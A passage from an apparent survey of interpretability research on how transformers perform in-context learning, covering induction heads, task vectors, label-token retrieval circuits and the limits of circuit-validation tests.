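Their data came from Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The researchers drew a fixed set of K chains at random and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from them. Each layer had one attention block and one MLP.

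Suppose, with three states, that a sequence so far reads A B A C A B A. One can count how often each state occurs, which gives A four times out of seven. Or one can count pairs, and notice that A was followed by B twice and by C once. The second method is better, because A has never followed A here. A model can also use either count in two ways:

| | Counts of single states | Counts of pairs |
|---|---|---|
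| Estimates the probabilities from the sequence | Predicts the states that have been common | Predicts the states that have followed the current one |
| Identifies which of the K chains it is reading | Recognises the chain by its common states, then uses the stored table | Recognises the chain by its pairs, then uses the stored table |

The first row is task learning, which works on chains the model has never seen. The second is task recognition, which predicts well from a shorter sequence but fails on new chains.

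All four strategies appeared, depending on K and how long the model had trained. Almost every model began by counting single states. Models trained on few chains then learned to recognise those chains, first by single states and gradually by pairs. Models trained on many chains switched abruptly to estimating probabilities from pairs.

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit behind each strategy by replacing one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. The model estimates from pairs using a statistical induction head, which works like an ordinary induction head but averages all the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In the example, it would attend to B, C and B, and give B a probability of two thirds.

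The circuit that recognises a chain from pairs is quite different. Gibson and colleagues call it a task recognition head, although it needs both MLPs as well as attention. (It has nothing to do with the recognition heads that Yang and colleagues found by looking at label words.) The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, the second layer's attention averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the last MLP combines the average with the current state:

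φ = (1/n) · Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

Here sᵢ is the state at position i, and ψ is the function that the last MLP computes. The average φ is a task vector. When the researchers copied it from a sequence from one chain into a sequence from another, the model made predictions for the first chain. The vector seems to encode how probable each stored chain is, as the Bayesian account suggests, rather than the transition probabilities.

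Hendel and colleagues had found similar vectors in language models, but they didn't identify the components that build them. The small model provides a complete example of a circuit that builds such vectors. An explanation based only on attention heads would miss the model's stored tables of probabilities, which are in the MLPs.

### Diversity, speed and capacity

Two thresholds in K, the number of chains, determine which circuit dominates. The first, at about 94 chains, depends on which circuit forms faster. The statistical induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of K, while recognition takes longer as K grows. An early lead reinforces itself because the circuit that predicts better gains influence over the output and then receives most of the training signal. Near the threshold, runs that differed only in their random seed either formed an induction head early or never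 did.

Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast the model learned each side. When they slowed the learning of attention to the previous state, without changing what the model could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they helped recognition by giving the last MLP the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. These results are strong causal evidence that learning speed decides the outcome here.

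The second threshold, at roughly 7,000 chains, seems to depend on capacity. Between the thresholds, a model first forms an induction head and generalises well, but with enough further training, task recognition replaces it. Above the second threshold there are too many chains to store, so the model keeps estimating from the sequence. The 7,000 figure is less certain because it comes from extrapolating how long the replacement takes, and a second method gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one hidden layer from the last MLP lowered the threshold tenfold.

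So a researcher who examined a model trained on 1,000 chains could correctly report an induction head at one point in training and a task vector at a later one. Yin and Steinhardt saw a similar order in the Pythia models, where induction heads appeared early and function vector heads later. But many of Pythia's induction heads persisted, perhaps because a model with hundreds of heads has room for both mechanisms.

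One would also expect the switch to be abrupt, because the circuit has two interdependent parts. In a simplified model with two main parameters, one controls attention to the previous state and the other controls the matching. Each is of little use without the other, so the loss is almost flat at first. Small statistical regularities in the sequences slowly push both parameters in the right direction until they reinforce each other and the loss drops.

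Task vectors can generalise too, which may be the most important result for the question of credit. If the vector is large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities and the training data are varied enough, the simplified recognition circuit predicts new chains about as well as an induction head. The full transformer still went through the usual four phases when the researchers prevented its second layer from attending selectively, and therefore from forming an induction head. Ordinary training produced induction heads because they formed sooner, even though the task didn't require them.

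### A task that copying can't solve

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) also used two-layer models in *Beyond Induction Heads*, but theirs had only attention layers, followed by a classifier. Each prompt has four labeled items and then an unlabeled fifth. The items come from 64 classes, and each of three tasks assigns 32 labels to those classes differently. The four labeled examples don't have to include an item like the fifth, so the model can't rely on copying a label and has to infer from the examples which task applies.

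The model went through three circuits in training. The first used only the query and reached 30–40% accuracy, about what guessing among three tasks would give. The second also used the labels, but without using which item each belonged to, and reached about 75%. The third joined each item to its label in the first layer, used these pairs in the second layer, and reached 100%. The first layer of this circuit performs the function of a previous-token head, so learning to copy and learning to identify a task share a step.

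Minegishi and colleagues suggest that circuits like the second one explain why language models did well with random labels in Min and colleagues' tests. Their small model did get better at prompts with shuffled labels when this circuit formed. But in a version with two tasks, where they worked out why reading labels alone helps, the benefit depends on a quirk of the set-up. The query has two possible labels, one for each task, and no label is used twice in a prompt. If one of the two appears among the examples, it must be wrong, so the model can choose the other. With K classes, one of them appears with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the model guesses. The expected accuracy is 79% for eight classes and 56% for 32, and the trained models matched the theory closely.

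This trick doesn't work for a language model that classifies reviews, because the right label, such as "positive", usually appears among the examples. So language models probably benefit from random labels for a different reason.

Small changes to the data also determined which circuits appeared. With a single task, accuracy rose in one phase instead of three, and when the answer was also available to copy, the same network formed an ordinary induction head. With 128 or more classes, the model did not form the circuit that used only labels. When items of the same class varied a lot, it did not form the early circuits that relied on memorised pairs.

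To check whether the final circuit exists in a language model, the researchers gave GPT2-XL reviews with two labelled examples. In early layers, label tokens attended more to their own reviews, and in later layers, the end of the prompt attended more to the labels. This fits the circuit and most other accounts equally well, because induction heads, function vectors and retrieval all require some head to read the labels. The researchers also did not remove anything from the model to test whether these attention patterns mattered.

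### How the task selects the mechanism

These experiments show that in-context learning can have several mechanisms, and that the choice of toy task can determine which one researchers find. Linear regression suits gradient descent because every prompt has a new function and the algorithm has a simple formula. A task with five recurring concepts suits task recognition. Both results are correct, but a general account based on either would describe the training data as much as the capability. This is a form of streetlight bias, since regression is popular partly because its exact solutions are known.

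Natural text is closer to a mixture of these tasks. The relation between countries and capitals recurs throughout training, so a model can store it and then only has to recognise it in a prompt. The surname of a minor character, or the meaning of "foo" in one prompt, may occur in only one document, so the model has to get it from the context. If the results on Markov chains carry over, a language model should have circuits of both kinds and rely on different ones for different prompts. When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads instead of one, the heads specialised in different circuits.

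This would help explain why induction heads mattered more in Crosbie and Shutova's tests with invented labels than in Yin and Steinhardt's mostly familiar tasks. It also fits Şahin and colleagues' finding that models with much weaker copying still learned to form plurals and past tenses. But we can't apply the thresholds of 94 and 7,000 to language, because nobody can count the "chains" in English and a language model can store far more of them than a two-layer network can.

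## Tracing a whole circuit and the case for retrieval

Gibson and colleagues could trace complete circuits because their models had only two layers and read only artificial sequences. Gao and Gao tried to do the same in language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using prompts with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". They conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval, because the model finds earlier examples of the same class as the query and copies their label. Other researchers had already found that the label tokens are where a model would keep the information for such a lookup.

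### Label tokens as storage

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four classification datasets. They blocked the label tokens in the examples from attending to any earlier text. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' answers a lot, but doing it in the last five, or isolating random other tokens instead, changed them hardly at all. In deep layers, the amount of attention from the end of the prompt to each label also predicted which label the model would choose. So label tokens seem to collect information about their examples early on, and later layers read it. The researchers tested the first step with an intervention, but their evidence for the second is only a correlation.

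Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed a circuit with three steps. The model encodes each text at the token just before its label (usually a colon), then merges this encoding into the label token. At the end of the prompt, it attends to labels whose texts resemble the query and copies them. To test this, they cut the attention that each step requires in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored 68.6% with four examples and 50.7% with none:

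| Attention cut, in all layers | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| From the example texts to the token before each label | −30.6 |
| From the query text to the end of the prompt | −28.4 |
| From the token before each label to the label | −3.4 |
| From the labels to the end of the prompt | −10.2 |
| *No examples at all, for comparison* | −17.9 |

Cutting equal numbers of random connections lowered performance by less than 2 points. If the model used the examples only by reading their labels at the end, the last cut should have removed all 17.9 points of their benefit, but it removed 57%. The merging step mattered even less. Cho and colleagues call their circuit dominant but also describe several bypasses, such as information passing from earlier colons to later ones. "Dominant" is fair for reading the labels, but the evidence for the merging step is weak.

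Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning*, asked whether the information stays at the label tokens or moves into one task vector. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, a single vector was enough for naming capitals. They then gave the model strings of letters, labelled 1 if longer than five characters and 0 otherwise. One example can't establish this rule, because the model has to find the boundary between short and long. Accuracy was 78% with examples, 61% with a task vector averaged over many prompts, and 66% with activations copied from all the label tokens.

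They conclude that task vectors don't exist for such tasks, which is too strong. Guessing would score 50%, so the single vector supplied 39% of the benefit of the examples and the label tokens supplied 57%. On a similar task with digits, the averaged vector did slightly better than the label tokens (62% versus 60%). The results suggest that more of the information stays spread over the label tokens when a rule takes several examples to establish.

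### Following one prompt

None of these studies established exactly what a label token stores, which heads write it or what makes the model read it. Gao and Gao worked this out mainly in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers of 32 heads. Suppose it reads this prompt:

```
line    sentence                             label   class
1       The lift was broken               -> bar     complaint
2       We laughed all the way home       -> foo     pleasant
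3       My parcel arrived crushed         -> bar     complaint
4       The children adored the show      -> foo     pleasant
query   I want my money back              ->         complaint
```

The last column isn't in the prompt, so the model has to work it out and store it at the label tokens. About twenty "writer" heads in layers 10 to 23 attend from each label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the residual stream at the label. The label token then holds a value (the label's identity) and a key (the class of the sentence before it). Gao and Gao call this a slot, like a cell in a computer's memory.

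At the final arrow, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the class of the query. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare this class with the keys. The keys on lines 1 and 3 match, so the readers copy "bar" from those lines. About a third of the readers' effect reaches the logits directly. Other heads and MLPs in the last six layers turn much of what the readers collected into logits.

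Two further groups of heads control this lookup, and one of them acts as a gate. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read must still attend to something. In that case, the readers attend to the first token of the prompt, called an attention sink. In this prompt, "bar" and "foo" each occur twice. Sixteen early heads detect the repeats, and later heads gather the signal at the final arrow, where it lowers the readers' match score for the sink, so more of their attention goes to the labels.

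The share of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels is

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

where n of the N labels match, L is the match score of a matching label, S is the score of the sink, and r accounts for the remaining tokens. The scores are relative to a label that doesn't match, which counts as zero. To use invented numbers, let n = 2, N = 4, L = 1.5 and r = 1. If the sink's score is 3, the matching labels get 28% of the attention. If the gate lowers that score to 0, they get 69%, although they match no better than before.

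Any attention head with such scores obeys this formula, so the test is whether L, r and S stay the same when the prompt changes. Gao and Gao fitted them to prompts with twelve examples. The fitted values predicted attention fairly well on prompts with only one example per class, but failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where more than 90% of heads attended to the matching labels less than predicted. Each head seems to divide a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels.

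The other group, about two dozen "brake" heads, corrects for the order of the examples. Readers attend more to recent labels, which favours "foo" in this prompt because it is the label on line 4. The brake heads cancel this bias by lowering the score of the most recent label.

### Evidence from pairs of prompts

Gao and Gao measure the answer by its margin:

margin = log p(right label) − log p(wrong label)

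The margin uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds for the right label by e, or about 2.7. A margin of 0 means the model gives both labels equal probability, and a margin of 2 nats means odds of 7.4 to 1 for the right label. On twelve-example prompts with invented labels, Qwen's average margin was 0.68 nats, or odds of about 2 to 1.

Most of their experiments use two prompts that match token for token except in one place. They copy an activation from one prompt into the same position in the other and measure how much of the difference in margin this reproduces.

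In one pair, exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout changed the margin by −7.2 nats. Copying only the value vectors at the label tokens, in layers 21 to 29, reproduced 86% of this change. In another pair, the labels stayed the same but a compliment replaced a complaint, so that one label followed a sentence of the other class. This changed the margin by −2.9 nats. For the eight readers that attend most selectively, the effect of the new sentence came through the keys (−0.55 nats) and not the values (+0.10), while the effect of exchanging the labels came through the values (−2.16) and not the keys (+0.56). This is strong evidence that a label token stores information about the label separately from information about the sentence before it.

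As a control, they replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. The margin changed by only 0.08 nats, so the answer depends on the class of the sentence and hardly on anything else about it. They also compared each group of heads with random heads from the same layers, and tested the groups on new prompts. Removing 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads barely changed it. Removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads.

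One experiment has a causal and exact result but provides no evidence about the circuit. When the two prompts differ only in their labels, copying the keys and values at the label tokens in *every* layer reproduces the whole change exactly. Gao and Gao explain that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the prompts have no other difference.

The circuit also shows how a search that removes one head at a time can miss a mechanism. No head in Qwen writes more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, and removing any one head causes a loss of at most 0.14 nats. In Llama-3.2-3B, no single removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but removing the 24 strongest brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats.

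Some of the connections between the parts are weaker than the parts. When Gao and Gao copied the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the opposite classes, this reproduced about 60% of the change in Qwen's answer, about half in Llama, and all of it in SmolLM3-3B, their third model. Only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on Qwen's answer went through those readers' queries. Removing the heads that detect repeats eliminated about half of the gate signal, and Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from.

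The gate is also much weaker in Llama. When no label repeated, Llama still answered with a label on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen. The researchers count a step as replicated in another model if the effect has the same sign and beats the controls, and they note that effect sizes differ by up to a factor of three. Some differences are larger. Changing the class of one sentence moved the margin by 2.87 nats in Qwen but only 0.23 in Llama, although the numbers of prompts also differed. The models appear to share a design, but this doesn't mean it matters equally in all of them.

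To find out why a model would have a gate, Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task. The transformers learned to store and read labels but didn't form a gate when copying was always rewarded. The researchers then made the right answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated, so copying helped only when a label did repeat. Four of five models learned this version of the task, and all four formed a gate. This is good evidence that a gate can form because copying is sometimes a mistake, as it would be in most ordinary text.

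### When the labels have meanings

With meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", a model can rely on what the words mean as well as on the examples. Gao and Gao separated the two influences by running each prompt twice, once with the ordinary labels and once with the labels flipped:

R = (ordinary margin + flipped margin) / 2

P = (ordinary margin − flipped margin) / 2

R is the part of the margin that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the words. The margin in favor of the label that the examples support is R + P with ordinary labels and R − P with flipped ones. If a model's margins are 5 nats and 1 nat respectively, then R is 3 nats and P is 2 nats.

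In the three main models, R was between 2.7 and 2.9 nats and P between 2.2 and 2.7. A lookup that copies whichever label goes with the matching class can contribute to R but not to P, because it would copy "food" as readily as "animal". The circuit can therefore account for only about half of the margin with ordinary labels.

What produces P is less clear. Gao and Gao removed the MLPs outside their circuit, which reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels and 1.1 with invented ones. They take this as evidence that word meaning comes from outside the circuit. But before the removal, Qwen's margins on these prompts were 5.4 and 1.6 nats. If both losses are from Qwen, removing the MLPs eliminated about 70% of the margin in each case. The MLPs may simply be important for everything the model does with these prompts.

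Even the part of the circuit that follows the examples needed more heads to copy real words such as "animal" than invented labels such as "foo". The heads identified with invented labels preserved only a quarter to a half of R when the researchers disabled the others at the end of the prompt. In Qwen, they had to add 110 heads. Some of the added heads had also attended to the right labels when the labels were invented, but had hardly affected the answer.

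The same calculation provides an internal account of flipped labels. Wei and colleagues had found that larger models follow flipped labels more readily than small ones. In the Qwen3 family, the balance shifts gradually with size:

| Parameters | Follows the examples (R) | Follows word meaning (P) | Margin with flipped labels (R − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
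| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

All four models have readers, brakes and a gate, so the larger ones don't need a new component to follow flipped labels. Word meaning and the examples both have more influence in larger models, but the influence of the examples grows faster. The combined effect of the brakes that hold down word meaning also rose with size, from 1.7 to 4.0 nats. This correlation comes from only four models in one family, so it isn't enough to establish that the brakes cause the shift toward the examples.

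The table is also evidence against Krishna Kumar's claim that models of this size can't override the meaning of labels with a few examples. In the smallest model, the examples multiply the odds of the label they support by about 2.9, but the meaning of the words cancels this almost exactly, so the model would seem to ignore the examples if we looked only at its answers.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) had already described the same kind of copying as a fault. They gave models examples with correct or incorrect labels and decoded a prediction at every layer. The predictions were similar in early layers but diverged after a critical layer, and accuracy then declined in the runs with incorrect labels. They found late heads, which they called "false induction heads", that attend to the incorrect labels and copy them. Removing these heads reduced the decline.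 But a head that copies the label of similar examples would also give the wrong answer here, because it copies the label whether it is false, flipped or invented.

### Are the readers induction heads?

Gao and Gao describe the readers as "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class". But when they removed the sixteen heads in Llama-3.2-3B that scored highest on a standard induction test, the margin rose by about a nat. The readers had been attending mostly to the sink, and after the removal they attended more to the labels. So the heads that look most like induction heads had been weakening the lookup.

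This contradicts a simple version of the induction hypothesis, in which the heads that repeat random tokens also do the matching in few-shot prompts. It also supports Variengien's warning, in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, against judging heads by their behavior on random tokens. In Qwen, the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores also affected the gate signal much less than the heads that detect repeated labels did.

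The result is surprising because Crosbie and Shutova found that a larger Llama model became much less accurate with the labels "Foo" and "Bar" when they removed the top 3% of its induction heads, a similar share to the roughly 2.4% that Gao and Gao removed. The results may differ because the two groups replaced the heads' outputs differently. Crosbie and Shutova used the heads' average outputs on ordinary sentences, while Gao and Gao averaged over their own labelled prompts, which preserves whatever the heads do on all such prompts. The models and tasks also differ. Removing the brakes also raises the margin but leaves the model biased towards the latest label, so a higher margin doesn't mean that the removed heads are useless.

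The readers still closely resemble induction heads. The writers record the class of a sentence at its label, much as a previous-token head records the preceding token, and the readers use that record to find what to copy. This supports part of the fuzzy induction hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues, that a model can continue a pattern when the current text only resembles earlier text. The experiments are a reasonable test of the hypothesis because they specify what kind of resemblance should matter. Changing a sentence altered the answer only when it also changed the sentence's class.

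But the hypothesis also allowed the *output* to be fuzzy, whereas the readers copy the exact label from the prompt. It predicted that the same heads would copy random tokens, and the result in Llama is evidence against that.

Results from training are another reason to distinguish the two abilities. Gao and Gao tested two open models from the OLMo-2 family, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, at several stages of training. Both could copy a repeated label at the earliest stage tested. The larger model could pick a label by class only later, by 630 billion tokens, and the smaller one still couldn't after 4 trillion. So a model can have literal induction without this kind of in-context learning. Perhaps the smaller model has suitable readers but can't supply them with the class of each sentence.

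Other work has stretched the term "induction" further. For sums that are off by one, such as 1+1=3, Ye and colleagues propose that previous-token heads detect, at each answer, that it differs from the expected one, and that later heads use this information to help add one to the new sum. They call this "function induction". It has the same two steps as ordinary induction, but the heads pass on an operation instead of a token.

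These similarities are real and may show that models reuse a simple design. But if an induction head is any head that uses earlier examples to continue a pattern, saying that induction heads drive in-context learning only restates what in-context learning is. Claims about narrower kinds of head are more informative. Heads that match on class account for most of the sentence labelling in Qwen, while heads that score well on random tokens do not, at least in the one Llama model where Gao and Gao report how removing them affects the answer.

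### Is in-context learning retrieval?

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* covers only a small part of in-context learning. The main experiments test two-class labelling of short sentences with up to twelve examples, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. Gao and Gao write of everything beyond the limits they set, "Outside it we have not looked." They include the words "in this setting" in both the abstract and the discussion when they describe in-context learning as retrieval, but the title has no such qualifier.

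Within the setting, the case for a lookup is strong. The query's class has to match a key, and the readers copy the label stored with it. But this explains less well how the model determines what to look up. To use the prompt about complaints, the model must first detect that a broken lift and a crushed parcel have something in common. Gao and Gao treat the heads that do this as supplying the circuit's input, not as part of the circuit.

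That earlier step can determine whether the model learns anything. Their models never learned rules based on a word's third letter, on digits or on whether something was odd or even, however many examples they got. A linear probe couldn't recover these classes from the model's activations at the arrow. When the researchers wrote the missing class into both the matching label tokens and the query, accuracy on odd-or-even prompts rose from 50% to 71%. Writing it into only the label tokens or only the query hardly helped. The lookup can therefore work on a new kind of class, but only once something has computed that class.

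Gao and Gao also report no step that resembles gradient descent. They are right that nothing in the circuit looks like repeated correction of errors, and this is evidence against gradient descent over many steps. But it doesn't distinguish a lookup from a single gradient step, because the two are almost the same calculation when the weights start at zero.

Retrieval in this sense can't explain abstractive tasks. In the prompt about capitals that ends with Egypt, no label token holds "Cairo". The model could look up what the pairs have in common, but it would still have to recall the answer. If that lookup also counted as retrieval, the term would cover function vectors, which the retrieval account was supposed to differ from.

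*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides a more detailed test, in which models see five examples of adding a hidden number k. If the examples include "41→58" and "12→29", then k is 17, and the answer for "7→" is 24. The query doesn't contain any information about k, so the model has to get it from the examples. Llama-3-8B-instruct was right 87% of the time.

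They searched for a small set of heads whose combined output would make the model add k without any examples. Three of the 1,024 heads were enough for 79% accuracy, with thirty others supplying only their average output over all values of k. Measured this way, the three heads provide about 90% of the benefit. Removing the information they carry from five-example prompts lowered accuracy to 43%, eliminating about half of the benefit. Either other heads can partly replace them, or the model has another way to get the answer. The search method also mattered. Its first stage found 33 heads that together gave 85% accuracy, while the 33 heads that scored highest by Todd and colleagues' method gave only 31%.

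The three heads read mainly from the label tokens, as the readers in Qwen do, but they extract the difference between each label and its input. At the token "58" in the example above, this is 58 − 41 = 17. They still extracted each label's own difference when k varied between the examples. Each head represents k in six dimensions. Four of these dimensions repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers and so track the last digit, and the other two change more slowly and track the approximate size. Later layers have to combine k with the query.

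This differs from retrieval as Gao and Gao describe it. The heads don't need to find the example most like "7", because every example gives the same k. They also can't rely on copying the answer, because "24" may not appear in the prompt. Ye and colleagues designed their accuracy tests so that the right answer to the final sum was never the answer to an example, and all six of their models still improved as they got more examples.

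| Task | What heads read at the label tokens | What they add at the query | Can the model copy the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with invented labels (Gao and Gao) | The label and the class of its sentence | The label whose class matches | Yes |
| Adding a hidden number (Hu and colleagues) | The difference between the label and its input | That difference | Usually not |
| Sums that are off by one (Ye and colleagues) | Probably the mismatch with the expected sum | Parts of the operation "add one" | No, in the accuracy tests |

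All three tasks depend on information at the label tokens, so storing information there may well be a general part of in-context learning. Looking up a match for the query is more specific to classification, where different examples call for different answers. When every example demonstrates the same operation, a model is better off combining them. This fits the finding by Wang, Wang and colleagues that the query usually had less influence than the other examples on which examples the FV heads read.

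## Whether a partial explanation can pass the usual tests

Hu and colleagues' three heads seemed to be almost the whole mechanism when they worked nearly alone, but only about half of it when the researchers removed the information those heads carry. Several studies have examined how much circuit researchers' standard tests of such claims can miss.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traces how GPT-2 small finishes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Mary and John visit a shop and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". They scored the model by F, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, averaged over sentences. The intact model M scored 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over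 the other. Their circuit C has 26 attention heads.

A circuit is faithful if it scores about as well as the whole model when the heads outside it supply only average outputs:

|F(M) − F(C)| is small

It is complete if it also responds to damage as the model does. For any set K of the circuit's heads, removing K from both should leave similar scores:

|F(M ∖ K) − F(C ∖ K)| is small for every K

It is minimal if it has no idle parts. For each head v, there should be some set K whose removal makes v matter:

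|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large for some K

Faithfulness alone can't show that an explanation has missed a duplicate circuit. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for a score of 4, and a researcher finds only one. That circuit scores 4 by itself, so it is perfectly faithful. Only the completeness test reveals the omission. It removes the known circuit from both the model and the explanation, after which the model still scores 4 using the other circuit, while the explanation has nothing left and scores 0.

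In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output seemed central, but removing all of them lowered the score by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues added the backup heads to their circuit, which reached 87% of the model's score. The circuit also looked complete when they removed random sets of heads or whole categories of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, building each one head at a time, they found some for which the circuit's and the model's scores differed by up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire original score. A simpler circuit without the backup heads matched the model's score about as well as the full one, so this measure of faithfulness gave no reason to prefer the better explanation.

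Wang and colleagues also left every MLP in place when they tested the circuit, so the 87% is for 26 heads plus all the MLPs. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. They reported these gaps, but it would still be easy to summarise the result misleadingly as "a circuit of 26 heads explains 87% of the behaviour".

### Many explanations for one network

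A harder problem arises if several incompatible explanations all pass. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every sub-network and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed every consistent way to read the neurons in each of these as logic gates. They found 536 such readings per sub-network on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

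They also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two algorithms have different intermediate steps. To test each one, the researchers changed the neurons that supposedly hold an intermediate step and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they could be matched to the network in 159 ways.

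Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations per network from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since many of the 85 sub-networks may differ by only a connection or two. XOR also has just four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, so it rules out few explanations, whereas a language task can supply thousands of different prompts. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, and language models learn far more than four tasks. On the other hand, the problem grew with network size, and the last few layers alone of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but think that anyone who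 relies on this should show why, which seems fair.

An explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, but to say that one mechanism accounts for most of a capability, we need to know which mechanism the model actually uses. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions, and physicists accept both. Similarly, if we want a circuit only as a tool for predicting and controlling a model, we may not care whether another would do as well.

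Chen, Jin and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-2, on the task with Mary and John (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026). They trained a search to find a small set of connections that does the task when all others are set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. Both chose the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are meaningful but that none of them is *the* mechanism.

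Whether GPT-2 normally runs both circuits is less clear. Removing the first circuit left 93% of the second one's connections in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when nearly everything else is turned off. The same method even found a version with three connections, and GPT-2 probably doesn't ordinarily do the task that way. Like a transplanted function vector, a circuit found by such a search may show what a model can do under unusual conditions rather than what it does by default.

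### Comparing circuits with random ones and with each other

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from short programs, which makes the right circuit certain. These behaved as an ideal circuit should. The other four came from trained models, and did worse:

| Strict test | Question | Circuits from trained models that passed |
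|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Does the circuit outscore the full model about as often as the reverse? | None |
| Independence | Once the circuit is gone, is the remaining performance unrelated to the model's original performance? | Induction |
| Minimality | Does every connection matter more than an irrelevant one would? | Induction, docstrings |

The docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of computer code. The circuit for Mary and John and the one that completes a range of years with a later year failed every test. Both were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so they were far from arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary and John circuit and 50% from the year circuit without much loss.

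The induction circuit did best of the four, which counts in favour of that mechanism. But the circuit comes from a toy transformer, so the result adds little to the case for induction heads in large models.

Beating random components is also a weak test of whether a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing the same number of random components of the same types, which meets the usual standard. But removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much harm. With one extraction method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

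The circuits were so interchangeable because they shared most of their parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink. The model may need such components for nearly everything, so finding them in a circuit for addition reveals little about how the model does addition.

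Circuits made of smaller units (individual neurons) were much more specific, with gaps of 27 to 29 points, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. The choice of method also changed component circuits more than the choice of task did. Circuits from two methods on the same task overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for circuits from one method on two different tasks.

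Yin and Steinhardt compared the effects of removing function vector (FV) heads, induction heads and random heads, but these comparisons don't show how much of the damage from removing FV heads is specific to few-shot tasks. Kapl and colleagues found that removing FV heads also raised the loss on ordinary text, so part of the fall in few-shot accuracy could come from general damage to the model. General damage is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because researchers select FV heads for their ability to restore the correct answer when the labels are shuffled.

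### One circuit for two mechanisms

Most automatic methods score each connection on every prompt in a dataset, average the scores and keep the best connections. This assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested the assumption by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was to recall which object is in which box, given a list of boxes and their contents. They kept the top 5% of connections in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On their scale, 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than disabling everything:

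| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

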